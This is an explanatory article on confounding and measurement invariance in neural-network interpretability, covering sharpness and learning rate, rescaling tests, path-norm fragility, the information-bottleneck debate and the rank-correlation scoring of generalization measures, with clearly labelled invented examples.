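# Confounding in interpretability research: testing whether an internal quantity explains a neural network's behaviour

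## How a training setting can link an internal quantity to behaviour

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, by looking at what happens inside them. Nobody writes a network's inner rules by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards how it arrives at its answers. One common method is to measure an internal quantity in each of several networks, show that it rises and falls with their performance, and conclude that it explains that performance.

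Confounding is the most familiar reason that an internal quantity can seem to explain a network's behaviour when it doesn't. Two things can rise and fall together because a third affects both. In northern countries, for example, ice-cream sales and burglaries both go up in summer, though neither causes the other. In research on neural networks, the third thing is often a setting the researcher chose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

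### Networks and how they learn

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of numbers, into an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. It does this in layers, each of which multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable numbers (the *weights*), adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. An *internal quantity* is any number that a researcher computes from weights or activations. *Behaviour* is how the network responds to inputs, including its accuracy on inputs it was not trained on.

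Training means finding good weights. The *loss* is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples with known answers, and *gradient descent* lowers it in small steps. At each step the program works out the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The factor η is the *learning rate*, or step size. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, so they also have to choose the batch size. They choose the number of layers, their width, the activation function, the loss function and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns slopes into steps. All of these are *training settings*, and the numerical ones are called hyperparameters. The result also depends on the random starting weights and the order of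 the batches. A *seed* fixes those random choices, so training with the same settings but two different seeds gives two different networks.

A network's *generalization gap* is its error rate on new data (test error) minus its error rate on the training data. A network that gets 1% of the training images wrong and 10% of new images wrong has a gap of 9 percentage points. When every network in a study has the same training error, comparing their test errors is the same as comparing their gaps. In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) trained an image classifier at a range of learning rates, with five seeds for each, and stopped every run at 99% training accuracy so that the training errors would match.

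### Why the learning rate fixes sharpness

*Sharpness* is how fast the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. It is the internal quantity with the longest record of claims about generalization. A solution is called sharp if the loss rises quickly around it and flat if the loss rises slowly. The usual measure is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives).

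The learning rate η limits the curvature at which gradient descent can settle. Suppose the loss along one weight *w* is ½*aw*², which has curvature *a* and its minimum at zero. The slope is *aw*, so one step of gradient descent changes *w* to (1 − η*a*)*w*. If *a* is larger than 2/η, the factor 1 − η*a* is below −1, and every step overshoots the minimum and lands higher on the opposite side.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a valley of curvature 20. At a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.8, so gradient descent converges. At 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and gradient descent diverges.

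Cohen and colleagues found that the threshold also applies to real networks, whose loss landscapes are not parabolas. When they trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set, sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss kept falling over the long run. That value is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 at 0.02. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, sharpness tends to drop again near the end of training, so the loss function also affects the final value. Under SGD, sharpness does not settle at one value, but larger steps and smaller batches still reduce it.

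The learning rate, which is chosen before training, therefore largely determines the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sharpness, as they define it, is related to generalization.

### Two diagrams for one correlation

The learning rate also affects test error. In Kaur and colleagues' runs with small batches, larger learning rates gave lower sharpness and better accuracy on new images. Two causal diagrams fit that pattern. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first, while leaving everything else alone, would change the second.

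- **Mediator:** learning rate → sharpness → test error. The learning rate changes sharpness, and the change in sharpness changes the test error.
- **Confounder:** sharpness ← learning rate → test error. The learning rate changes sharpness and, separately, changes the test error by some other route, perhaps by altering which features of the images the network comes to rely on.

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. A *confounder* affects both the internal quantity and the behaviour, which makes them vary together, and at least part of its effect on the behaviour does not pass through the internal quantity. Mediation and confounding can occur together, as when sharpness mediates only part of the learning rate's benefit.

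Finding another way to flatten the solution should improve accuracy under the first diagram but not under the second. The diagrams also call for different handling of the data. A researcher must hold the learning rate fixed to measure the effect of sharpness on error, but must let sharpness vary to measure the effect of the learning rate, because fixing a mediator blocks part of that effect.

### Six invented networks

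The following numbers are invented. Someone trains six networks, three at a low learning rate and three at a high one, and measures each.

| Learning rate | Sharpness | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| low | 8 | 12 |
| low | 10 | 11 |
| low | 12 | 12 |
| high | 2 | 8 |
| high | 4 | 7 |
| high | 6 | 8 |

When the six networks are pooled, sharpness and error are strongly correlated. The mean sharpness is 7 and the mean error is 9.67. The products of each network's two deviations from these means add up to 36. The squared deviations add up to 70 for sharpness and 25.33 for error, so the correlation coefficient is 36/√(70 × 25.33), or about 0.85, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line.

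Among the low-rate networks alone, the flattest and the sharpest both have an error of 12%, and the one in the middle does slightly better. The correlation between sharpness and error is exactly zero in this group, and it is also zero among the high-rate networks. The pooled correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two groups.

The best-fitting straight line through all six points has a slope of 0.51, so it predicts that cutting a low-rate network's sharpness from 10 to 4 would lower its error by about 3 points. The lines through the separate groups are flat, so they predict no improvement.

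The six networks do not prove the second diagram, because three per group are too few to detect a modest slope. The groups also do not overlap in sharpness. Every low-rate network has a sharpness of 8 or more, and every high-rate network has a sharpness of 6 or less. The table would look the same if the learning rate affected error only through sharpness, with a threshold at 7.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, gives the formula for removing a confounder in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Writing do(X) for "someone sets X", as opposed to merely observing it, the formula is

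P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

To apply the formula, we find how Y depends on X separately at each value z of the confounder, then average over those values. Here that would require the error of a high-rate network with a sharpness of 10, and the table contains no such network. Later sections describe how to fill this gap by varying many settings or by finding pairs of settings between which sharpness and accuracy do not change together.

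Published tables can contain less data than the invented one. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports a refined sharpness measure for classifiers of handwritten digits. At a learning rate of 0.001, the measure is about 73,102 and accuracy is 0.968; at 0.05, they are 168 and 0.985. At 0.1, sharpness rises to 3,668 and accuracy falls to 0.977, so lower sharpness still goes with higher accuracy even where the trend in learning rate reverses. But each learning rate has only one seed, so no runs can be compared *within* a learning rate, and both diagrams predict the same table.

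Researchers still make this inference. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) compares two optimisers over several learning rates. SGD with momentum gave flatter solutions and smaller generalization gaps than AdamW, and the paper concludes that optimiser and learning rate shape the solution, whose shape in turn "strongly predicts generalization". This is a fair claim about prediction across those settings. Read as a causal claim, it matches the mediator diagram, in which the settings change flatness and flatness changes generalization. A comparison between settings cannot distinguish this from the diagram in which the settings affect flatness and generalization separately.

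A link seen in one setting may not hold in others. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found that sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) trained simple recurrent networks and found that larger learning rates gave flatter solutions that performed worse on long sequences.

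### Three claims and the evidence for each

"Sharpness explains test error" can mean that sharpness predicts error, that changing sharpness would change error, or that sharpness is the mechanism by which training produced the error. In the last case, a high learning rate helped *because* it flattened the solution.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels that match these claims. Association questions are about what we observe, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and sales records are enough to answer them. Intervention questions are about the effect of an action, such as what happens if the shop doubles the price. Past sales cannot answer this, because whatever made the price high earlier may also have changed what customers did. Counterfactual questions are about a particular case that has already happened, such as whether the aspirin stopped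 this headache. Evidence from one level cannot answer a question from a higher one, no matter how much of it we collect.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to language models. Its running example is a chatbot refusing harmful requests. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that an observer can read refusal off the layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer may hold some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. The confounder diagram therefore also applies inside a single trained network, with no training setting involved.

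If researchers overwrite the activations with other values and the rate of refusal changes, they have interventional evidence that changing those activations affects refusal on the prompts they tried. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a specific prompt on an occasion when it complied.

A claim of **prediction** has the fewest requirements. The correlation has to hold in networks that weren't used to find it, and the claim has to name the population it covers. In the invented example, sharpness is a good guide for comparing networks trained at mixed learning rates but useless for choosing among seeds at one rate. Prediction is a respectable aim, since someone who must pick a network without fresh test data may not care why the guide works. Joshi and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and reply that without an explanation, we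 can't tell when the success will stop. They cite cases where classifiers trained on activations failed once the data changed.

To show that changing an internal quantity changes behaviour, an experiment must change that quantity while keeping the training settings fixed. Sharpness cannot be adjusted directly. The weights determine both sharpness and behaviour, so any method of lowering sharpness changes the weights and may alter something else too. Joshi and colleagues raise the same concern about edits to activations, whose effects may reflect the source of the new values or the strength of the edit as much as the variable of interest. A careful claim therefore names the intervention, as in "lowering sharpness by this method, at this learning rate, lowered the error by this much."

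**The claim about mechanism** requires still more evidence. Flattening a solution might reduce error when someone does it deliberately, even if a high learning rate reduces error mainly in another way. Similarly, aspirin can cure headaches, but someone who took it and then slept may have recovered because of the sleep.

Average error across the six networks falls from 11.67% at the low learning rate to 7.67% at the high one, a total effect of 4 percentage points. The part of this effect that passes through sharpness is the amount error would drop if we trained at the low rate but gave each network the sharpness it would have had at the high rate. If error dropped the full 4 points, sharpness would account for the whole effect. A drop of 1 point would make its share a quarter, and no drop would mean that the learning rate works entirely by other means.

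That comparison is counterfactual, because ordinary training never produces the hybrid network. Pearl notes that nobody can go back and see how patients who took a drug would have fared without it. With a network, a researcher can restart from the same seed and change only the learning rate. Kaur and colleagues reused the same starting weights across their settings, and their results with large batches do not fit the hypothesis that large learning rates help by lowering sharpness. But restarting from the same seed produces only the two real networks, one for each learning rate. To define the hybrid, the researcher must still decide what to hold fixed while sharpness alone changes.

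Claims about parts of a trained network have a similar limit. Joshi and colleagues point out that if overwriting the activations of a few components changes the output, those components are sufficient to shift the behaviour, on average, over the tested inputs. Calling them *the* mechanism also implies that the behaviour needs them and that no other set of components would work as well. Knocking the components out, as well as restoring them in a damaged run, helps test whether they are necessary. Showing that they are unique requires a separate search for alternatives.

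In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of evidence implied by the wording of 185 claims with the level the methods could support, and found that the wording went further in 53.5% of the claims. Language models did most of the labelling, and their agreement on the level of the wording was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The result also depends on how verbs are interpreted. The scheme places "encodes" at the counterfactual level, though many researchers use it to mean only that a classifier can recover the information. When the team stopped counting gaps that rested on conventional verbs or on the word "the", the figure fell to 47%. The study measures how readers could interpret the claims and does not test whether the findings are right.

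Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, read ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions on which a causal claim depends, though six discussed assumptions in part. They chose the ten deliberately, so the count is weak evidence of how common the omission is. The coders also found no such section in a further 30 papers, but they worked from titles and abstracts, where one would be unlikely to appear.

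Their remedy takes little work. Authors should say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what happens to the conclusion if that assumption fails. For example, someone who reads the pooled correlation of 0.85 as the effect of sharpness should write down the assumption that the learning rate affects test error only through sharpness.

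## Checking that the measure reflects what the network computes

Before asking whether a training setting confounds a correlation, a researcher can run a test that takes less compute and needs only one trained network. The researcher changes the weights in a way that keeps the output the same for every input, then computes the internal quantity again. The original and changed networks make the same errors on new data, so any difference in the quantity between them cannot explain their behaviour. A quantity that changes in this test is also easy to confound, because a training setting can change it without changing the network's outputs.

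### Sharpness and the rescaling argument

The usual measure of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue λ_max of the Hessian, fails the test. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss *L* with respect to each pair of weights. At a minimum, moving the weights a small distance ε in the sharpest direction raises the loss by about ½λ_max ε².

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed how to make λ_max as large as we like without changing the function the network computes. They used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So if we multiply all the weights going into a layer of ReLUs by α and divide all the weights coming out by α, the two changes cancel.

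The smallest network that shows this has two weights:

output = θ₂ · relu(θ₁*x*)

Suppose the training data consist of one example, *x* = 1 with correct answer *y* = 1, and the loss is half the squared error. As long as θ₁ is positive, the loss is ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)², which is zero wherever θ₁θ₂ = 1. At any such point the second derivative is θ₂² with respect to θ₁, θ₁² with respect to θ₂, and 2θ₁θ₂ − 1 = 1 with respect to both. The Hessian is therefore

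| | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | θ₂² | 1 |
| θ₂ | 1 | θ₁² |

and its eigenvalues are 0 and θ₁² + θ₂². At (1, 1) the sharpness is 2. At (10, 0.1) it is 100.01. Both networks output *x* for every positive *x* and 0 for everything else.

The difference comes from measuring changes on the same absolute scale for weights of very different sizes. Adding 0.01 to θ₂ at (1, 1) changes the output for *x* = 1 from 1 to 1.01. At (10, 0.1), the same addition is a tenth of θ₂, so it changes the output from 1 to 1.1 and raises the loss a hundred times as much.

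The learning rate can determine which of these two solutions training reaches, because it caps the sharpness at 2/η. At η = 0.1 the cap is 20, so training can end at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). At η = 0.01 the cap is 200, so training can end at either. Training this network at both rates from varied starting weights could therefore give lower sharpness at the higher rate, even though every run computes the same function.

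For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled to make the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λ_max, arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. So if one solution generalizes better than another, the better one has an equivalent that is sharper than the other. In deeper networks the same rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once, so counting sharp directions does not avoid the problem.

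Rescaling also undermines two older definitions of flatness. One measures the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within some tolerance. Because rescaling gives an infinitely long curve of equivalent weights, that volume is infinite for every minimum, so all minima count as equally flat. The other definition uses the highest loss within a distance ε of the minimum. In the two-weight network with ε = 0.1, the highest loss near (1, 1) is about 0.011. Near the equivalent minimum (0.1, 10), it is at least 0.5, because a step of 0.1 can set θ₁ to zero, which makes the network's output zero. Dinh and colleagues could not build a similar counterexample for a variant of this second definition that searches only a random subset of directions.

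They also point out that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Some practitioners represent a weight vector as a length multiplied by a direction, and compute the direction by dividing a stored vector *v* by its own length. Multiplying *v* by any positive number then doesn't change what the network computes, but it can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp or flat with respect to *v*.

Dinh and colleagues built their sharp networks by hand, which limits their argument. They accept that, among solutions found by standard training, those that generalized well had tended to be flatter. Their proof rules out the idea that a low λ_max *in itself* makes a network generalize. It leaves open whether λ_max is a useful guide among networks trained in similar ways, an empirical question for later sections.

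### Adaptive sharpness and the scale of the outputs

The obvious repair is to measure each change to a weight as a fraction of that weight. Kwon and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name *adaptive sharpness*. In the worst-case form that Andriushchenko and colleagues use, it is the largest rise in loss,

*L*(*w* + δ) − *L*(*w*),

over all changes δ for which the vector of ratios δᵢ/|*wᵢ*| has length at most ρ. They average this over small batches of training examples.

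If two networks differ only by a rescaling that preserves the function, every change to one has a counterpart in the other with the same ratios and the same resulting loss, so the two maxima are equal. For small ρ at a minimum, adaptive sharpness is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of a modified Hessian, in which we multiply the entry in row *i* and column *j* by |*wᵢ*||*wⱼ*|. In the two-weight network, all four entries become 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the largest eigenvalue is 2 in each case.

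Andriushchenko and colleagues checked that the repair also covers the rescalings available in modern architectures. Many networks contain normalization layers, which bring activations to a standard size, so the scale of the weights just before such a layer has no effect on the output. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, one can multiply one of the matrices that compute attention and divide its partner. All of these are multiplications of weights, so the same proof applies. (With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the cancellation between layers is only approximate.)

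Adaptive sharpness still depends on the size of the outputs. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so multiplying all the scores by 5 changes no label and no error rate, but it does change the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the classifier is more confident in the correct label. Suppose a classifier has one weight *w* and one training example, *x* = 1, which it gets right whenever *w* is positive. The loss is log(1 + e^(−*w*)), and for small ρ the adaptive sharpness is roughly ρ*w*/(1 + e^*w*). At *w* = 2 that is 0.24ρ. At *w* = 10 it is 0.00045ρ, about five hundred times smaller, although the two classifiers agree on every input. Once a network has fitted its data, further training tends to enlarge the scores in this way.

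One fix, which Andriushchenko and colleagues take from earlier work, is to divide the scores for each input by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. This suits a study of error rates, which don't depend on the scale of the scores. If the study concerns the quality of the network's stated confidence, however, dividing out the scale would remove part of what the researcher wants to explain.

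This check takes a few minutes on a real ReLU network. The researcher multiplies one layer's weights and biases by 10, divides the next layer's weights by 10, confirms that the outputs agree up to rounding error, and recomputes the measure. The researcher then multiplies the last layer by 5 and computes the measure again. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a constant also stays the same when the function does, and adaptive sharpness can be invariant and still predict generalization poorly.

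### The path norm and the fragility audit

Ordinary changes to training produce networks that compute slightly different functions and perform about equally well, so one can also test whether a measure stays nearly the same across them. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) kept the data and architecture fixed, altered one training setting at a time, and compared the change in each measure with the change in test error.

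The main example is the *path norm*. To compute it, one squares every weight in the network, feeds in an input of all ones, adds up the outputs, divides by the number of training examples and takes the square root. Squaring makes all the weights positive, so in a plain ReLU network the outputs add up to the sum, over every path from an input to an output, of the product of the squared weights along that path. The two-weight network has one path, and its path norm is θ₁θ₂, which is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The path norm therefore passes the rescaling test that sharpness fails, which makes it a strong candidate.

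Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. They recorded the path norm for training sets of 100 to 50,000 images and, separately, as training progressed.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows | Path norm during training |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | starts near 100,000 and falls steadily | near 500, then slowly falls |
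| Adam, 0.01 | near 0.1, with no steady direction | climbs from about 0.01 to 1 |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls ten-thousandfold | drops fast, then rises moderately |

The test error was similar in all three cases. Someone who saw only the first row could conclude that more data lowers the path norm and so improves generalization. The second row, from the same network and the same pictures, would not support that conclusion.

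The last column shows a further problem. The network classified every training image correctly after about 27 passes through the data with SGD, and after about 114 with Adam at the same learning rate. The path norm then fell with SGD and rose with Adam, while test error changed little. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps enlarging the scores once the labels are right, so output scale would affect the path norm as it does adaptive sharpness. They consider this mechanism plausible but did not isolate it.

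To measure the instability, they trained three architectures on each of two datasets, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. They then took all pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other and calculated the typical factor by which the measure differed within a pair. For the path norm, this factor was about 2.9. They also compared these pairs with pairs that differed only in seed, and found that most of the spread came from the training settings rather than chance.

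Two networks with the same error can compute different functions. Each can misclassify 8% of the test images but disagree about which ones, so a measure that differs between them may reflect a real difference in what they compute. Zhang and Louis consider a related objection, that optimisers shape what a network learns and a good measure should reflect this. They agree, and recommend comparing networks either when each first fits its training data or under a change that provably preserves the function.

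They prove one such result for networks with normalization layers. Training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) produces a network that computes the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay. Only the size of the weights differs. When they raised the growth factor in a small classifier of handwritten digits, the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed. The path norm stays the same when scale is shifted between two ReLU layers, but it still rises when weights grow in a way that a normalization layer cancels. This is the clearest evidence in the audit because it doesn't require judging which changes to training count as minor.

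A measure can also be too steady. PAC-Bayes bounds are mathematical guarantees about the error of a network with random noise in its weights, and researchers often use the quantities in them as measures. The version that Zhang and Louis single out is

√[(‖*w*‖²/4σ² + log(*n*/δ) + 10) / *n*]

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, σ is the amount of noise the trained weights can absorb, *n* is the number of training examples and δ sets the confidence level. It varied less than the path norm, by a typical factor of 1.7 between networks of near-equal error, and a variant that takes the size of each weight into account varied by only 1.09.

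But the standard version gave nearly the same curves for three datasets of very different difficulty: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST, and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The test errors differed clearly, lowest for digits and highest for photographs, and fell at different speeds as the training set grew. Within one architecture and one set of hyperparameters, the measure gave almost no information about which task the network would do well.

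### A measure that ignores training

As an alternative, Zhang and Louis recommend a bound from earlier work by Louis and a co-author that depends on functions instead of weights. Imagine drawing a network's weights at random, without training, and let *P* be the probability that the resulting function happens to label every training example correctly. If *P* is relatively large, the architecture leans towards functions that fit these data. The bound then says that, with high probability, the error *e* of a function drawn at random from those that fit satisfies

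−ln(1 − *e*) < [ln(1/*P*) + ln *n* + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (*n* − 1)

where δ and γ are the two permitted chances of failure, one for the draw of the training data and one for the draw of the function. With invented numbers, take 10,000 examples and set both chances to 1%. If ln(1/*P*) is 1,000, the error is below 9.7%. If harder labels push ln(1/*P*) to 3,000, the limit rises to 26%.

This bound ranked the three datasets correctly and rose as Zhang and Louis replaced more of the training labels with wrong ones. They also shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits. Applying one fixed shuffle to all images doesn't change the task for a fully connected network, because every unit receives every pixel and the architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. The bound stayed at 0.142 under this shuffle. When they shuffled the training and test images independently, which destroys the task,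 the network's error rose to about 0.5 and the bound to 0.532. For ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels, the fixed shuffle raised both the error and the bound, as it should.

This stability has a drawback. The formula does not include the optimiser, the learning rate or the length of training, so the bound cannot explain why one training recipe beats another, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge. They estimate *P* with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of infinitely wide networks that leaves out how real networks learn new features of the data. The guarantee also applies to a randomly drawn function, not to the particular network that someone trained. The bound is calculated from the architecture and the data rather than from a trained network's weights or activations, so it is not an internal quantity in the sense used here. It works best as a baseline. If this simple calculation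 already predicts the pattern of errors, a measure taken from the trained weights should add something to that prediction.

### Whether networks compress information

A measure can also depend on how researchers choose to compute it. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the *information bottleneck*, a theory that networks generalize because they discard unneeded information about their inputs.

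The theory uses *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average. If *X* is the input and *T* the activations of a layer, then

*I*(*X*;*T*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T*|*X*)

where *H*(*T*) is the entropy of *T*, or how uncertain we are about it, and *H*(*T*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked this quantity in small networks with hidden layers of 12 units down to 2. The inputs were all 4,096 strings of twelve zeros and ones, each with a yes-or-no label. The activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

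Over 50 random starts, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the layers gain information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lose information about the input in a much longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the randomness of SGD and believed it to be "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting".

Their networks, however, contain no randomness once training ends, so each input produces exactly one pattern of activations and *H*(*T*|*X*) is zero. With almost any weights, two different inputs also produce two different patterns. A layer therefore carries the full log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits about the input throughout training, and the mutual information never changes. For inputs that vary continuously, it is generally infinite. To get a value that changes, researchers either add imaginary noise to the activations or sort them into bins and treat everything in a bin as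 identical, although the network itself has neither noise nor bins. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) analyses the effect of such bins in a network with a single hidden unit, whose activation is tanh(*wx*) for a normally distributed input *x*. The two outermost bins hold activations beyond ±0.933. About 9% of inputs land in them when *w* is 1, rising to about 87% when *w* is 10. The binned activation then reveals little more than whether *x* was positive, which is one bit. So as the weight grows, the measured information rises and then falls. With ReLU, negative inputs all give an activation of zero while positive ones spread over more and more bins, so the measured information only rises. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh network will appear to compress.

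The rescaling test also detects this fault. A network without an activation function outputs *w*₂*w*₁*x*, so its outputs are identical whether the weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). If we imagine adding noise of variance 1 to the hidden unit, the unit carries 0.5 bits about a normally distributed input of variance 1 with the first pair of weights and 3.3 bits with the second.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the original result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers, and it was also absent when they used two other estimators. A larger network trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU, though in a single training run. Saxe and colleagues also tested the tanh network with bins spaced evenly before the activation function instead of after it, which makes the bins much finer for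 outputs near −1 and 1. Most layers of the tanh network then showed no compression either.

They tested separately whether the randomness of SGD causes compression and whether compression causes good generalization. Tanh networks compressed just as much when trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes that randomness. Compression and good generalization also did not reliably go together. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted modestly, while networks without activation functions never compressed and generalized well or badly depending on how much data they had. Part of the intuition held up. When 70 of 100 inputs were pure noise, the hidden layer lost information about those 70, but this happened while it was learning from the other 30, not in a later phase.

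Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated mutual information wrongly, and pointed to a ReLU network that showed both phases. Their complaint was partly justified, because ReLU activations have no upper limit and Saxe and colleagues had set one range of bins for the whole network, based on the largest activation at any point in training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and stages of training, so with a single range, all the activations in some layers fall into the lowest bin. They instead set the bins separately for each layer at each stage, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values.

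With these bins, some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, though they differed only in their random starting weights. The average over 50 starts showed almost no change because the individual runs cancelled out. Networks with several other activation functions that have no upper limit did compress on average. So Saxe and colleagues were wrong if they meant that, to compress, a network needs an activation function that levels off.

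However, the result gives little support to the original explanation of generalization. Across random starts, Chelombiev and colleagues found no significant correlation between overall compression and accuracy. Only compression in the output layer was associated with higher accuracy, and that layer's activations are the network's answers, which become more alike within a class as more of them are correct. They also found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, increased compression and prevented overfitting. This training setting could produce both effects separately, as in the confounder diagram, so the finding isn't clear evidence for the theory.

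Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, removed the estimation problem by training networks that rounded their activations to 256 possible values per layer and computed with the rounded values. Because the binning was part of the network's computation, the mutual information was finite and exact. Averaging over 50 runs on the original task, they found compression in the output layer with both tanh and ReLU. They also found it in the last hidden layer with tanh, but not in any hidden layer with ReLU.

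They also trained a ReLU network with a two-unit bottleneck layer on handwritten digits. It showed slight compression in its hidden layers and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks reached over 95%, and their information stayed at its maximum throughout, even with rounded activations. On this task, the more accurate networks discarded no measurable information about which image they had received.

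Lorenzen and colleagues had hoped to settle the controversy but concede that they did not, since whether compression appears still depends on the architecture. The 2017 claim holds only in part. Small tanh networks do lose information about their inputs in the last layers, and this is not purely an artefact of binning, but the comparison with full-dataset training contradicted the claim that SGD's randomness causes the loss. The claim that compression explains generalization is also in doubt. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, a survey of about twenty studies, Geiger (2020) judged the evidence for a causal link less convincing than the evidence against one.

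Geiger also suggests reading a fall in the binned estimate as a sign that a layer's activations have shrunk towards a point or gathered into clusters. Either change lowers the estimate, whether or not any information is lost. Clustering by class is a real change in a network and may be worth studying, but researchers can measure it directly from the distances between activations. Those who still prefer mutual information should report the bins or noise level, repeat the analysis with at least one other setting, and show individual runs as well as their average.

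## Varying the training settings and conditioning on them

A measure that passes the rescaling test may still correlate with generalization only because a training setting affects both. The six invented networks differed in only one setting, so a researcher could not use them to check for this. If the researcher varies many settings across networks, some networks will share a learning rate but differ in other ways, and the researcher can recompute the correlation among those.

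*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures this way, and researchers still use its scores to judge new measures.

### Training 2,187 networks to the same loss

Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings: batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay, depth, width, and dropout (switching off a random share of the units at each training step). They chose three values for each, such as a depth of 2, 4 or 8 blocks of layers, and trained one network for every combination. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, all trained to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

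They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss on the training data reached 0.01, rather than after a fixed number of passes through the data. With a fixed number of passes, networks that learn quickly fit the training data more closely and the training loss alone predicts the generalization gap, so any measure that reflects how far training has gone would look successful. They used the loss rather than the error rate because the error stays at zero once a network classifies every training image correctly, while the loss keeps falling.

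They left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) for a similar reason. Networks trained with it generalize better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01, so a measure that only reflected the training loss would rank them correctly.

The matching was imperfect because, to save time, they estimated the loss from 100 random batches. The final values scattered around 0.01, and this small variation still correlated weakly with the gap (about 0.15). The stopping point also matters, since stopping at a loss of 0.1 instead halved the main score of their best measure, a form of sharpness, from 0.52 to 0.26.

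Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained every network for 100 passes and, for part of their analysis, kept only those with a training loss of 0.01 or less. They had not fixed that threshold in advance, and some of their comparisons between measures reversed when they removed it.

### Kendall's τ and the score Ψ

The first score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It compares the order of the networks by a measure μ with their order by generalization gap *g*:

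τ = [2 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σ_{i<j} sign(μᵢ − μⱼ) · sign(*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ)

Each pair of networks scores 1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, −1 if it has the smaller gap, and 0 for a tie. The average score across the pairs is between −1 and 1.

The six invented networks form 15 pairs. Nine of these pair a low-learning-rate network with a high-learning-rate one, and the low-rate network always has both greater sharpness and greater error. Among the three pairs within each learning-rate group, one agrees, one disagrees and one is a tie, so these pairs add nothing to τ. That makes τ = 9/15 = 0.6, all of it due to the learning rate.

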